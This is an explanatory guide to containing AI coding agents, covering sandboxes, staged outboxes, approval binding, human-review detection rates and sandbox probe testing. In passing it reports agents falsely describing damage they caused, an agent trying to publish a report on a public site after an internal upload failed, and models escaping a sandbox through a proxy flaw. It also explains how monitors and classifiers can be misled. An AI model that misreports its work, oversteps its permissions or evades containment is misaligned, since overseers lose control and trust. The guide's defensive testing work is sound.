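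The comparison favours Cordon for several reasons. Its designers wrote the workflows and chose risks that a check on the whole task should catch. They also adapted the existing defences themselves, and the makers of those defences might have configured them better. Each of the nine defences was tested separately, on five workflows, and a company using several together would probably stop more than 14 problems. The result is good evidence that Cordon's checks work on the problems they were designed for, but weaker evidence that they would catch all 45 if someone else had written the problems.

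Excluding the wait for approvals, tasks took 25 to 28% less time with Cordon than without it, mainly because Cordon cut short harmful runs that the plain agent would have continued. Harmless tasks wouldn't benefit in this way. Including the wait, the average task took 31.4 seconds if the reviewer approved every request, compared with 25.6 seconds for the plain agent.

To test Cordon on harmless tasks, Chen and colleagues used parts of two public benchmarks. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the plain agent scored 87.5% and Cordon 90%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, both scored 100%. The researchers attribute the τ-bench difference to chance. If the subset had 40 tasks, which would fit both scores, the difference would be a single task. Cordon doesn't seem to interfere with ordinary tasks, though the plain agent's perfect score suggests that the selected Terminal-Bench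 tasks were easy.

In 15 trials based on five scripted failures, Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to discard the staged changes, and the agent could continue its work every time. Git's ordinary restore command took 11 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences, because it ignores files that Git doesn't track. A more thorough Git clean-up removed these but still failed in three trials, where a file's permissions had changed. These figures are for changes that Cordon hadn't yet committed. None of these rollbacks can retrieve an email once it has left the outbox.

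### When the email needs a link from the upload

In the invented release, the upload and the email can't both wait in the outbox in their final form. The email has to contain a download link, and the hosting service creates the link only when it receives the package. (Some services build the link from the account and file name. The harness can then work it out in advance, and the problem disappears.)

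The agent could write the email with a placeholder for the link. The developer approves the upload and the email together, then the outbox program uploads the package, inserts the link and sends the messages. This needs only one approval, but the developer approves the email before the link exists. If the hosting service returned a link to an error page, every customer would receive it. Before sending anything, the program should therefore download the file from the new link and check that it is identical to the approved package.

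A partial commit avoids the incomplete email. The developer approves the upload, the agent gets the real link and writes the email, and the developer then reviews the email. This interrupts the developer a second time, and the task is no longer all-or-nothing. If the developer notices a mistake in the release notes and rejects the email, the package is already online. Removing it won't recall any copies people have already downloaded.

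The agent could also upload the package to a test account first. The developer would then see a complete email with a working link, and would learn whether the service accepts a file of that size and type. But the link in the final email has to be different, so this only postpones the problem. It also requires a second account and another upload, and somebody might send customers the test link by mistake.

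| Approach | What the developer sees before the email goes out | Main cost |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Placeholder | The email without its link | An automatic check has to catch a bad link |
| Partial commit | The final email | Two approvals, with the package online in between |
| Test upload | A complete email with a test link | A second account, and the live link is still missing |

For a message to every customer, the partial commit is probably worth the second approval, especially if the hosting service can keep a file unlisted. Only the company would then have the address of the uploaded package, so if the developer rejects the email, the company can remove the package before any customer has had the link. A company that publishes releases daily might reasonably prefer the placeholder with the automatic check, because a developer approving two steps every day may soon stop reading them.

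## Asking for approval of actions the agent describes

A reviewer can't inspect the results of some actions in advance, because the service has no preview or test account, no database transaction can hold the change, and the effect is permanent once the request arrives. For these actions, a developer can fall back on having the agent list what it intends to do. The harness carries out nothing on the list until a person approves it.

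Plan modes in coding agents use the same idea. The agent reads and searches the project, but normally makes no changes until the user accepts its plan. This works well for design decisions, because a user who reads "replace the compression library and update the tests" can object before the agent has spent an hour on it. It works less well for authorising external effects, because the agent still has to turn each sentence of the plan into tool calls after the approval, and the harness can't compare those calls exactly with a sentence.

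### From sentences to exact calls

Suppose the agent in the invented release writes, "I'll upload the package and email the customers the download link." The developer asked for exactly this and will probably approve it. But the sentence doesn't specify the hosting account, the file, the customers or the text of the email, so the developer imagines these details.

A structured plan lists the tool, the target and every value for each action. For a payment, that includes the recipient's account, the amount and the currency. The harness should build the list from the same stored values it will later send. If it displays the agent's summary instead, a reviewer could approve "refund $50" when the actual call refunds $500.

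GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system that runs agents automatically on software projects, separates requests from actions in this way. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent has no permission to write to the project. It can request an action, such as creating an issue (an entry in the project's list of faults and tasks), and a separate job with that permission carries it out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires these requests to be passed as a file of structured records, which a program checks before acting on them.

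The system can turn the records into a preview. GitHub's *Staged Mode* explains that the preview for a new issue contains the title, text, labels and assignees. The preview for a proposed code change includes the changed lines.

A reviewer also needs to see the final values. GitHub's system cleans the agent's text before publishing it, removing hidden comments and replacing links to unlisted sites with "(redacted)". If a harness cleaned the release email this way after the developer approved it, and the hosting service wasn't on the list, 400 customers would receive an announcement without a download link. The harness should clean the text before showing it to the reviewer.

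A plan can specify an exact target that is still the wrong one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared group of computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Even if a plan had included the job's number, the job might have belonged to somebody else. It would help to show reviewers where each target came from, such as the user's own message, a search result or the model's guess.

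GitHub's specification rules out many such guesses. An action can apply only to the item that triggered the run or to one the workflow's author specified, unless the author explicitly lets the agent choose.

### What the agent leaves out of a plan

A plan can list the exact calls an agent will make and still omit some of their effects. If the plan includes `./package.sh`, the agent may not know that the script deletes source files. Calls to a provider's systems can also have hidden effects. For example, a plan to delete the PocketOS volume could have named the right volume without mentioning that the backups were on it.

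The agent may also take steps it didn't foresee. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a run inside the company in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive and Claude then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A plan written before the failure would have listed only the internal drive. The harness therefore has to block any action that isn't in the approved plan, including a substitute for one that failed.

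The agent's description can also be false. In the 290 reports, some agents gave false accounts of the damage they had done. Because of this risk, Anthropic gives auto mode's classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Those could persuade it to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, since these may contain injected instructions.

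When Anthropic put the agent's explanations and the tool results back into the classifier's input, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. The test doesn't separate their effects, and a person may react differently from a model. But the result is still a good reason to put the exact calls at the top of an approval screen and the agent's reasons below them.

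Later steps may also depend on answers the agent doesn't have yet. In GitHub's system, the agent can refer to an issue that doesn't exist yet by a temporary identifier, which the system later replaces with the real number. The agent can also make one action depend on another, so that the later one doesn't run if the earlier one fails. The system doesn't undo actions that have already succeeded.

This is enough when only a value is missing, but not when the answer could change the agent's decision. If the hosting service replies that version 2.4 already exists, the agent might replace it, choose a new version number or stop. The approved plan should end at that point, and the agent should submit a new one.

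One advantage of a plan over separate requests is that the reviewer sees the actions together. In the outage example from Chen and colleagues, a plan that lists both reading the logs and sending the chat message gives the reviewer a chance to notice that a secret could pass from the logs into the message.

### Binding the approval to the run

Even a good review achieves little if the agent can run something else afterwards. Terraform, a program from the company HashiCorp, has a useful solution. Engineers use it to set up servers, databases and other online resources from a written description. Its plans come from a program that compares this description with what already exists, so they are more dependable than a language model's. But an agent's harness can copy the way it connects a plan to its execution:

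1. An engineer runs `terraform plan`, which works out the necessary changes without making them, and saves the result to a file.
2. Someone reviews the plan.
3. The engineer runs `terraform apply` with the file. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, Terraform then makes only the changes listed in it.

If the engineer runs `terraform apply` without a saved plan file, Terraform creates a new plan and asks for approval of it. With a file, it applies the saved plan without asking, as HashiCorp's *Command: apply* explains. Anyone who can run the command with the file can therefore carry out the plan, so an agent that proposes plans shouldn't also hold the credentials for applying them. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* adds that the options for customising a plan aren't available with a saved one, so nobody can use them to alter the plan after review.

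Terraform also checks whether the plan is out of date. Its record of the resources it manages, called the state, gets a higher serial number with each new version. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a saved plan contains the serial number of the state it was based on and an identifier for that series of states. Terraform compares both with the latest state before applying the plan.

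Suppose a developer approves a plan to delete an unused server when the serial number of Terraform's state is 41. A colleague then applies another change, which raises the number to 42. Terraform rejects the approved plan as stale, even if the colleague's change didn't involve the server. The developer has to review a new plan, but that is much less harmful than deleting a server the colleague has just started to use.

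The check covers only Terraform's record. If the colleague starts using the server without going through Terraform, the serial number may stay at 41, and the plan still matches. The plan may also match a month later if nobody has made changes with Terraform.

An agent harness should therefore check the live target just before it acts. The target could still change in the short time between the check and the action, which is the same kind of race that affects a supervisor inspecting system calls. Some services prevent this by accepting the expected version number with a request and refusing the request if the number is out of date.

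The harness can store the approved calls where the agent can't change them and calculate a hash of them, a short code that changes if any of the contents change. The approval then applies only to that hash. It should work only once and have a time limit. Unanswered requests need a time limit too. In *How to Add Human Review and Approval Gates to AI Agent Actions*, the security company Arcjet recommends treating silence as a rejection for anything irreversible.

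### Previewed outputs and recorded outputs

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists "stage and vet all writes" among the four security principles of its agentic workflows. But the system's staged mode doesn't connect the preview to what the workflow later executes. GitHub suggests that teams turn the mode on, run the workflow on a real event, read the preview, adjust the instructions until the output looks right, and then turn the mode off.

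The next run starts the agent again, so the model may write different text or request different actions. The preview is good evidence of what the workflow tends to produce, but, as with an unsaved Terraform plan, nobody has approved what the next run will produce.

The same system can also hold a particular set of actions for approval. A team can place the job that carries out the agent's requests in a protected environment, which may require a reviewer's approval or a waiting period. The agent finishes and its requests are recorded before this check, so after approval the job can process those requests without the model generating them again.

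This is much closer to Terraform's saved plan, but staged mode previews the actions instead of carrying them out. A team that uses the protected environment would therefore need another way to show the reviewer the recorded requests. By default, the setting also applies to a preparatory job, so a reviewer may be asked for approval before the agent has produced anything to review.

GitHub limits what an agent can request rather than expecting a person to approve every action. It argues in its specification that manual approval creates bottlenecks that defeat the purpose of automation. For example, a workflow can create only one issue per run unless its author raises the limit. Such a limit is useful even with a reviewer, because it restricts the damage from a careless approval.

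### How often people catch a dangerous request

By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in an earlier report. Anthropic ran an experiment to find out whether people notice dangerous requests, with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited through a research company.

The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment made for the study. They knew somebody was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

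Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals also determine how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. On this evidence, a person who clicks through requests adds very little to an automatic check.

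The evidence has some weaknesses. Anthropic published it to explain why it was making auto mode the default in its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake wouldn't have hurt them, and a developer whose live database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so we can't tell whether they or the classifier interfered more with ordinary work. And since each tester received only one dangerous command, the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points in a session. Still, 13.6% is so low that even moderately more attentive testers would have missed most of the dangerous commands.

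Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

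The classifier isn't a substitute for careful review either. It missed 17% of real actions that went too far, though that rate comes from only 52 cases. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single requests. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and 3% of single requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but not that they find the dangerous steps in them, since a user may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or needs more detail. A comparable test would hide one harmful action in an otherwise sensible plan and count how many people noticed.

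### Asking less often

A team can preserve a reviewer's attention by asking for it less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. It doesn't explain how the company measured this or how many people were involved, so other teams may get a different result.

A cut of that size would turn 60 requests in a session into about 10. If the number of earlier requests caused the decline in the experiment, the reviewer's detection rate would stay closer to 17% than to 5%. Even at 17%, the reviewer would miss about five in six dangerous commands, so the remaining requests also need to contain better information.

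Arcjet suggests holding actions for approval based on how hard they are to undo. Its candidates are payments, deletions, changes to credentials or contact details, and anything sent to many people. It warns that a queue nobody has time to read is worse than no queue, because it produces records of reviews that never happened. That goes slightly too far, since a hurried reviewer catches some mistakes, but a company shouldn't count approvals from such a queue as evidence that somebody checked the action.

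### Whether to remember an approval

Many users reduce the number of requests by telling the harness not to ask again. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had a rule nearly as permissive, such as one allowing all Python commands, since a Python program can do almost anything. It isn't clear whether these shares refer to all active users or only to those with rules. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

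NVIDIA argues that a harness should never store an approval for an action that would otherwise break the sandbox's rules. In its example, a user might have a good reason to let the agent change the shell's start-up file once. If the harness stores that approval, an attacker who later misleads the agent can add a command to the file without the user being asked again.

Zhong and colleagues take the opposite view in YoloFS, arguing that asking about every access would bring back the burden that makes people approve everything. YoloFS therefore saves the user's path rules in the project's settings for later sessions. Any new rule appears in the final review.

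The two positions are closer than they seem. NVIDIA's four tiers include standing exceptions for specific needs, and the tiers should keep requests rare enough for the user to consider each one. YoloFS stages writes, so even if a user permanently allows changes to the start-up file, a malicious command added there still appears in the list of changes before it can take effect.

Staging gives no such protection for reads. If the user permanently allows access to a private key because one command needs it, a hostile package in a later session can read the same key. NVIDIA's argument is stronger for reads, especially if the sandbox also has network access.

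A user's approval of one action can lead to a dangerous one being allowed later, even if nobody stores the approval as a rule. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had missed and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. In some cases, that evidence was the user's earlier approval of a similar action.

A harness can safely remember a refusal, because the worst result is a blocked command. It can also remember permission for a specific path where every change goes through review. For secrets, payments, deletions and messages, it should ask each time, unless someone has written a narrow exception in advance. A choice made mid-task, mainly to dismiss a dialog box, is a poor basis for a permanent rule.

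### Emailing 412 addresses

In the release, the agent gives the dedicated email tool the message and the name of a saved group of recipients. It chooses "customers", which seems correct, but the group is years old, and 12 of its 412 addresses belong to people who shouldn't receive the announcement.

A developer who sees only "email the customers" can't spot the mistake, because the agent's description is honest and nothing in the conversation shows that the group is out of date. Showing the total helps only a little, since a developer who expects about 400 recipients could take 412 for normal growth.

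The tool could show a random sample of 20 addresses. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the 12 wrong ones is

1 − C(400, 20) / C(412, 20) ≈ 0.45

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k addresses from n. More than half the time, every address in the sample would be correct. When a wrong one did appear, the developer would still have to recognise it as a former customer's.

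Showing all 412 addresses would technically reveal the mistake, but few people would check them one by one. The harness can instead compare the group with another source, such as the company's current billing records and its list of people who have unsubscribed, and put the differences first:

```
Send email:  412 recipients, from the saved group "customers"
  Active customers:        400
  Check before sending:     12
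    Account closed:          7
    Unsubscribed:            3
    Old test addresses:      2
Subject:     Version 2.4 is ready to download
Attachment:  none
Link:        leads to the approved package
Expires:     today at 17:00
```

The developer now has 12 addresses to consider instead of 412. The comparison can miss an error that appears in both sets of records, such as an address that a customer mistyped when signing up. But it finds the outdated entries without relying on the agent or on the developer's memory.

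The developer rejects the plan and tells the agent to use only active customers. The harness prepares a new list of 400 and shows that 12 addresses were removed and none added. The developer can then check whether the agent removed the wrong 12. Once the developer approves, the harness saves the addresses and the complete message, and the email tool may send only that message to those addresses.

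Suppose one customer unsubscribes and two more join before the email goes out. A strict version of Terraform's rule would reject the whole plan, and on a busy day the developer might have to approve it several times. A reasonable exception would let the tool leave out people who have unsubscribed, but never add anyone. The two new customers can receive a separate email after another approval.

The approval ends when the tool has sent the messages. For version 2.5, the harness can suggest the group of active customers again, but it should request new approval for the message and the new list of recipients.

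## Testing whether the arrangement holds

The example release now depends on a sandbox, a staged copy of the files, an outbox and a developer who reads what appears on the screen. If the agent never attempts anything forbidden, a sandbox that never started looks the same as one that works. Whoever approves the set-up therefore has to test it with actions it should block. The tests should run on a disposable copy of the project, with fake secrets and no live credentials, so that a failed test does no damage.

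### Four probes from a child process

A probe is a small program that attempts one forbidden action and records what happened. The tester asks the agent to run a script that starts the probe, because a probe started from the developer's terminal runs outside the sandbox, and a request to the agent's built-in file tool tests only the harness's permission rules.

| Probe | Expected result | What a different result means |
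| :- | :- | :- |
| Create a file outside the workspace | The real folder stays unchanged | The limit on writes is missing or doesn't cover child processes |
| Read an invented secret stored next to the real ones | An error, or no such file | A hostile package could read the real secrets too |
| Contact an unlisted host that the company owns | The connection fails and the host's log stays empty | Code in the sandbox can send data to strangers |
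| Add a comment to one of the agent's configuration files | An error, with no request for approval | The agent can change what the harness later runs outside the sandbox |

Three of these probes test the limits that NVIDIA considers mandatory, and the fourth tests its advice on secrets. With Claude Code's default settings, the secret will probably be readable.

The probe should try the unlisted host twice, once through the proxy and once directly. Some sandboxes put the proxy's address in an environment variable and rely on programs to use it. In those sandboxes, a program that ignores the variable can connect to any host.

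The tester should check the results from outside the sandbox. In a microVM or on a staging filesystem, a forbidden write can appear to succeed while the real folder stays unchanged, which is fine. If the invented secret is a unique string, the tester can also search for it in the agent's conversation, the logs and the staged files.

A probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to the sandbox, such as an office network outage that makes the unlisted host unreachable. The test should therefore pair each forbidden action with a permitted one, as Sandlock's ten checks do. The script should succeed in writing to the output folder and reaching a listed host. The tester should also run the probe outside the sandbox and confirm that the forbidden actions succeed there. If they don't, the probe itself may be broken.

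The tester should then start the probes from a hook, a local tool server and a package's installation script. Hooks and local tool servers often run outside a sandbox that covers only shell commands. If a probe succeeds from either one, the whole harness needs to run inside a boundary.

Ready-made tools can search more widely than four probes. *sandbox-probe*, from the security consultancy ControlPlane, runs inside a sandbox and lists the resources it can reach on the machine. To test a coding agent's sandbox, the user asks the agent to run the tool. ControlPlane warns that the tool doesn't protect against an agent that intercepts and rewrites the printed report. The tool's fast mode skips some folders and can miss sockets in them, so a sign-off should use the full scan.

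### Making each part fail

Many sandboxes work until one of their components stops. The tester should cause four such failures, and each should end in refusal.

To test how the harness handles an unsupported kernel feature or a missing component, the tester can start it on a virtual machine with an old kernel or remove a component such as Bubblewrap. Claude Code fails this test by default because it shows a warning but continues an unattended run without the sandbox. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true makes it exit at startup instead, which Anthropic suggests for organisations that require the sandbox as a security gate. Sandlock should pass this test, and its `check` command lists which features the kernel supports.

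The tester simulates a crash by stopping the proxy during a permitted upload. The upload should fail, and so should any attempt by the upload program to connect directly. If the supervisor crashes, the operations it was supposed to check should fail too.

A crash can also leave a task half finished. Chen and colleagues' recovery rules for Cordon are a useful guide to what should happen next. If Cordon had prepared a task but has no record that any command ran, it cancels the task. If it has partial records, it leaves the task for a person, because the records don't show how far the command got. If the crash happened during validation, Cordon starts validation again. External actions waiting in the outbox stay there. The tester should therefore stop the system at several points and confirm each time that a restart releases nothing by itself.

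To test what happens when a reviewer doesn't answer, the tester leaves a request open until its time limit has passed, then clicks "approve". The action should stay blocked both when the time limit passes and after the late click.

**An offer to rerun outside the sandbox.** The tester has the agent run a harmless command that the sandbox blocks. The harness should only report the failure to the model. If it also offers to run the command outside the sandbox, it fails the test, even though a careful user might say no. Similarly, in their hidden-damage tasks, Zhong and colleagues didn't count the damage as prevented when Codex made this offer. The tester should also check whether an old "don't ask again" rule accepts the offer automatically.

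### Planting a side effect for the reviewer

To test the review, a tester adds a harmless side effect to a copy of the packaging script, such as deleting a source file that nothing uses. The developer then reviews the release as usual. The tester needs to know whether the screen listed the deletion and whether the developer noticed it, because the two failures need different fixes.

If the deletion is missing from the screen in even one trial, the program that compares the files is faulty or doesn't cover that folder. The tester should repeat the trial with the deletion in a Makefile and then in a compiled program. A screen that lists actual changes should show the same deletion each time. If the deletion appears only when it is in the readable script, the screen probably relies on somebody reading the script.

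If the screen showed the deletion and the developer still approved it, the list may be too long or the deletion too far down. The company can shorten or reorder the list and test again.

A single trial shows little about a person's attention, so the company needs to repeat this test over several weeks. Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous requests late in a session, so some of the planted requests should come at the end of a busy day. Developers should know that these tests happen, but not when.

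Plausible side effects, such as a reset configuration file, make a better test than bizarre ones, because they are the kind Claude accepted in the hidden-damage tasks. Some reviews should contain a surprising but legitimate change. Otherwise a developer who rejects anything unusual would get a perfect score, even though they would hold up good releases. The harness has to discard the planted version even if the developer approves it.

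### Sending to a dummy recipient

To test the outbox, the tester uses their own mailbox and sets the mail service to refuse every other address, so that a message sent by mistake can't reach a customer.

1. The agent requests an email to the dummy address. The outbox should show the recipient and the full text, and the mailbox should stay empty.
2. The tester rejects the email and restarts the outbox program. The mailbox should still be empty.
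3. The agent requests another email and the tester approves it. Exactly one message should arrive, with the approved text.
4. The tester approves a third email and then changes one word or the recipient before it goes out. The outbox should refuse to send it.
5. The tester approves a fourth email and stops the outbox program just after the mail service accepts it. After a restart, the program should either recognise that it has sent the message or ask a person. It shouldn't send a second copy.

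Cordon's outbox records each action's destination, content, sources, approval, idempotency key and release status. A tester with such a record can compare the release status with the mailbox after every step. If a message has arrived while the outbox still lists it as pending, something is sending email by another route. The tester should also have a child process try to contact the mail server directly and check that the attempt fails.

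The fourth step tests a rule from Cordon's design, which ties each approval to one action, one recipient and one period of time.

### What 45 clean trials prove

Suppose the set-up fails in a fraction p of tasks. The chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

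The approximation, which statisticians call the Rule of Three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes it as very accurate for large n.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| -: | -: |
| 10 | 26% |
| 45 | 6.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

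For 45 trials, the shortcut gives 6.7% and the exact formula gives 6.4%, both about 6.5%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, 45 passes in a row would happen less than one time in 20. A company that runs 200 tasks a month could pass all 45 trials and still expect up to 13 failures a month.

The trials have to be independent and resemble the real work. Running the same write probe 1,000 times shows that the sandbox blocks that write, but it reveals little about other writes. A tester learns more about kernel limits from ten different probes than from repeating one. Repetition is more useful for testing models and reviewers, because their responses to the same test vary.

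Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows it was tested on, but a company can't conclude that it would fail in at most 6.5% of the company's own risky tasks. The workflows aren't a random sample of those tasks, and they cover only five kinds of risk. Success on one workflow also makes success on others of the same kind more likely, so the 45 results aren't independent.

### An opponent who looks for the weak case

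Tests on randomly chosen operations don't bound the failure rate under attack, because an attacker chooses which operations to run. Suppose one operation in 10,000 is an unusual file operation that gets past the sandbox's limits. A tester who tries 45 operations at random has a 99.6% chance of missing it. The resulting 6.5% upper bound on the failure rate is correct for ordinary work, where the actual rate is 0.01%. But an attacker who finds that operation can use it every time, which raises the failure rate to 100%. The attacker can also use it against any other company that runs the same product with the same settings.

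A low failure rate per attempt offers little protection if an attacker can keep trying, even without a clever search. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 10%. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude in the Gray Swan benchmark also succeeded far more often over 100 attempts than on a single one.

The company can only learn how the set-up would do against an attacker by having someone attack it. It can give a skilled tester, or an agent with strong cyber skills, a fixed amount of time to find a way out of a separate machine that holds nothing of value. If they fail, the company should record who searched, for how long and with what access, but it can't calculate the chance of an escape from that record.

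### Scoring seven layers from 0 to 4

A company choosing between products can't run all these tests on each one. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project, scores 26 products. Its first version is from March 2026, according to *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion article by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder. The project still describes its scores as awaiting community review.

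The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and records of what happened. Each layer gets a score for strength.

| Strength | Meaning | Example |
| -: | :- | :- |
| 0 | No enforcement | Unrestricted network access |
| 1 | The sandboxed program can avoid the limit | A proxy that programs may ignore |
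| 2 | Separate software enforces the limit, and an operator can change it | A proxy that receives all traffic |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the run | Landlock |
| 4 | The protected thing isn't in the sandbox at all | A microVM with no network device |

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how detailed the control is. E2B, a commercial service based on Firecracker, gets 4 for isolation but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can read secrets in its environment variables. Scoring isolation and credentials separately is useful, since a buyer who hears only "microVM" might assume the secrets are safe too.

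The scores leave out much of what this section tests. The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, gives no credit for human approval because the person, not the sandbox, provides the control. The guide also treats local destruction as fully addressed if isolation and file limits both score at least 2. A sandbox could meet that standard and still let the packaging script write directly to the source folder, where the bug would delete the developer's files.

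The strength score depends on the kind of mechanism, so a faulty proxy can get the same score as a sound one. Coder's chief executive tried to score the environment from which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face. He gave its network layer a 2, although a flaw in the proxy had let the models out. He couldn't score several other layers because the public accounts didn't include enough information.

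A score may also reflect stricter settings than the buyer will use. The guide scores products in their strongest configuration, which may explain why Claude Code gets 3 for isolation, files and network. By default, Claude Code can ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and the guide's rules limit a layer's strength to 1 if there is any way to bypass it. A company that keeps the default settings shouldn't rely on those scores.

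TechRadar's article points out two further gaps. No layer covers what to do after an escape, such as shutting down the agent or replacing stolen credentials, and the score for records doesn't measure how quickly a warning reaches a person. Both criticisms are fair, although they concern the company's response at least as much as the sandbox.

Nearly all the published scores are based on documentation, and the guide calls such scores preliminary. The project provides a program, ast-probe, that tests the layers from inside a sandbox. It is designed to be harmless, so to test whether a file is writable, for example, it opens and closes the file without writing to it. Some security systems allow a file to be opened but block writing, so the program can report a protected file as writable. It can also misidentify some virtual machines as unprotected computers, and it can't detect monitoring that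 runs outside the sandbox. Someone should check any surprising result by hand before changing the set-up.

When a company combines two products, the taxonomy assigns each layer the higher of their scores. This overstates the protection if the products cover different processes. For example, a strong network limit on shell commands does not restrict a tool server that only the weaker product covers. The guide sensibly recommends running ast-probe inside the combined set-up.

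### When to repeat the tests

A test result applies only to the versions and settings tested. NVIDIA recommends validating sandboxes regularly and reconsidering their limits as agents gain new features. ControlPlane runs its probe repeatedly and publishes reports on what has changed.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
| :- | :- |
| Update to the harness, sandbox, kernel or stored image | Probes and failure paths |
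| New hook, tool server, permitted host or credential | Probes, including from the new program |
| More capable model | Search for a way out |
| New reviewer or redesigned review screen | Planted side effects |
| Change to the outbox or mail service | Dummy recipient |
| Escape, leak or unexplained change | All of them |

Settings can also change unannounced, for instance when a developer permits one more folder to get a build working. The four basic probes take seconds, so the harness can run them at the start of every session and block the task if one gives the wrong result. This would also catch a sandbox that failed to start that morning, which a monthly test would probably miss.

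After an update, the company should restart its count of clean trials from zero. If it adds five clean trials on the new version to 40 on the old one, the resulting bound of 6.5% doesn't apply to either version.
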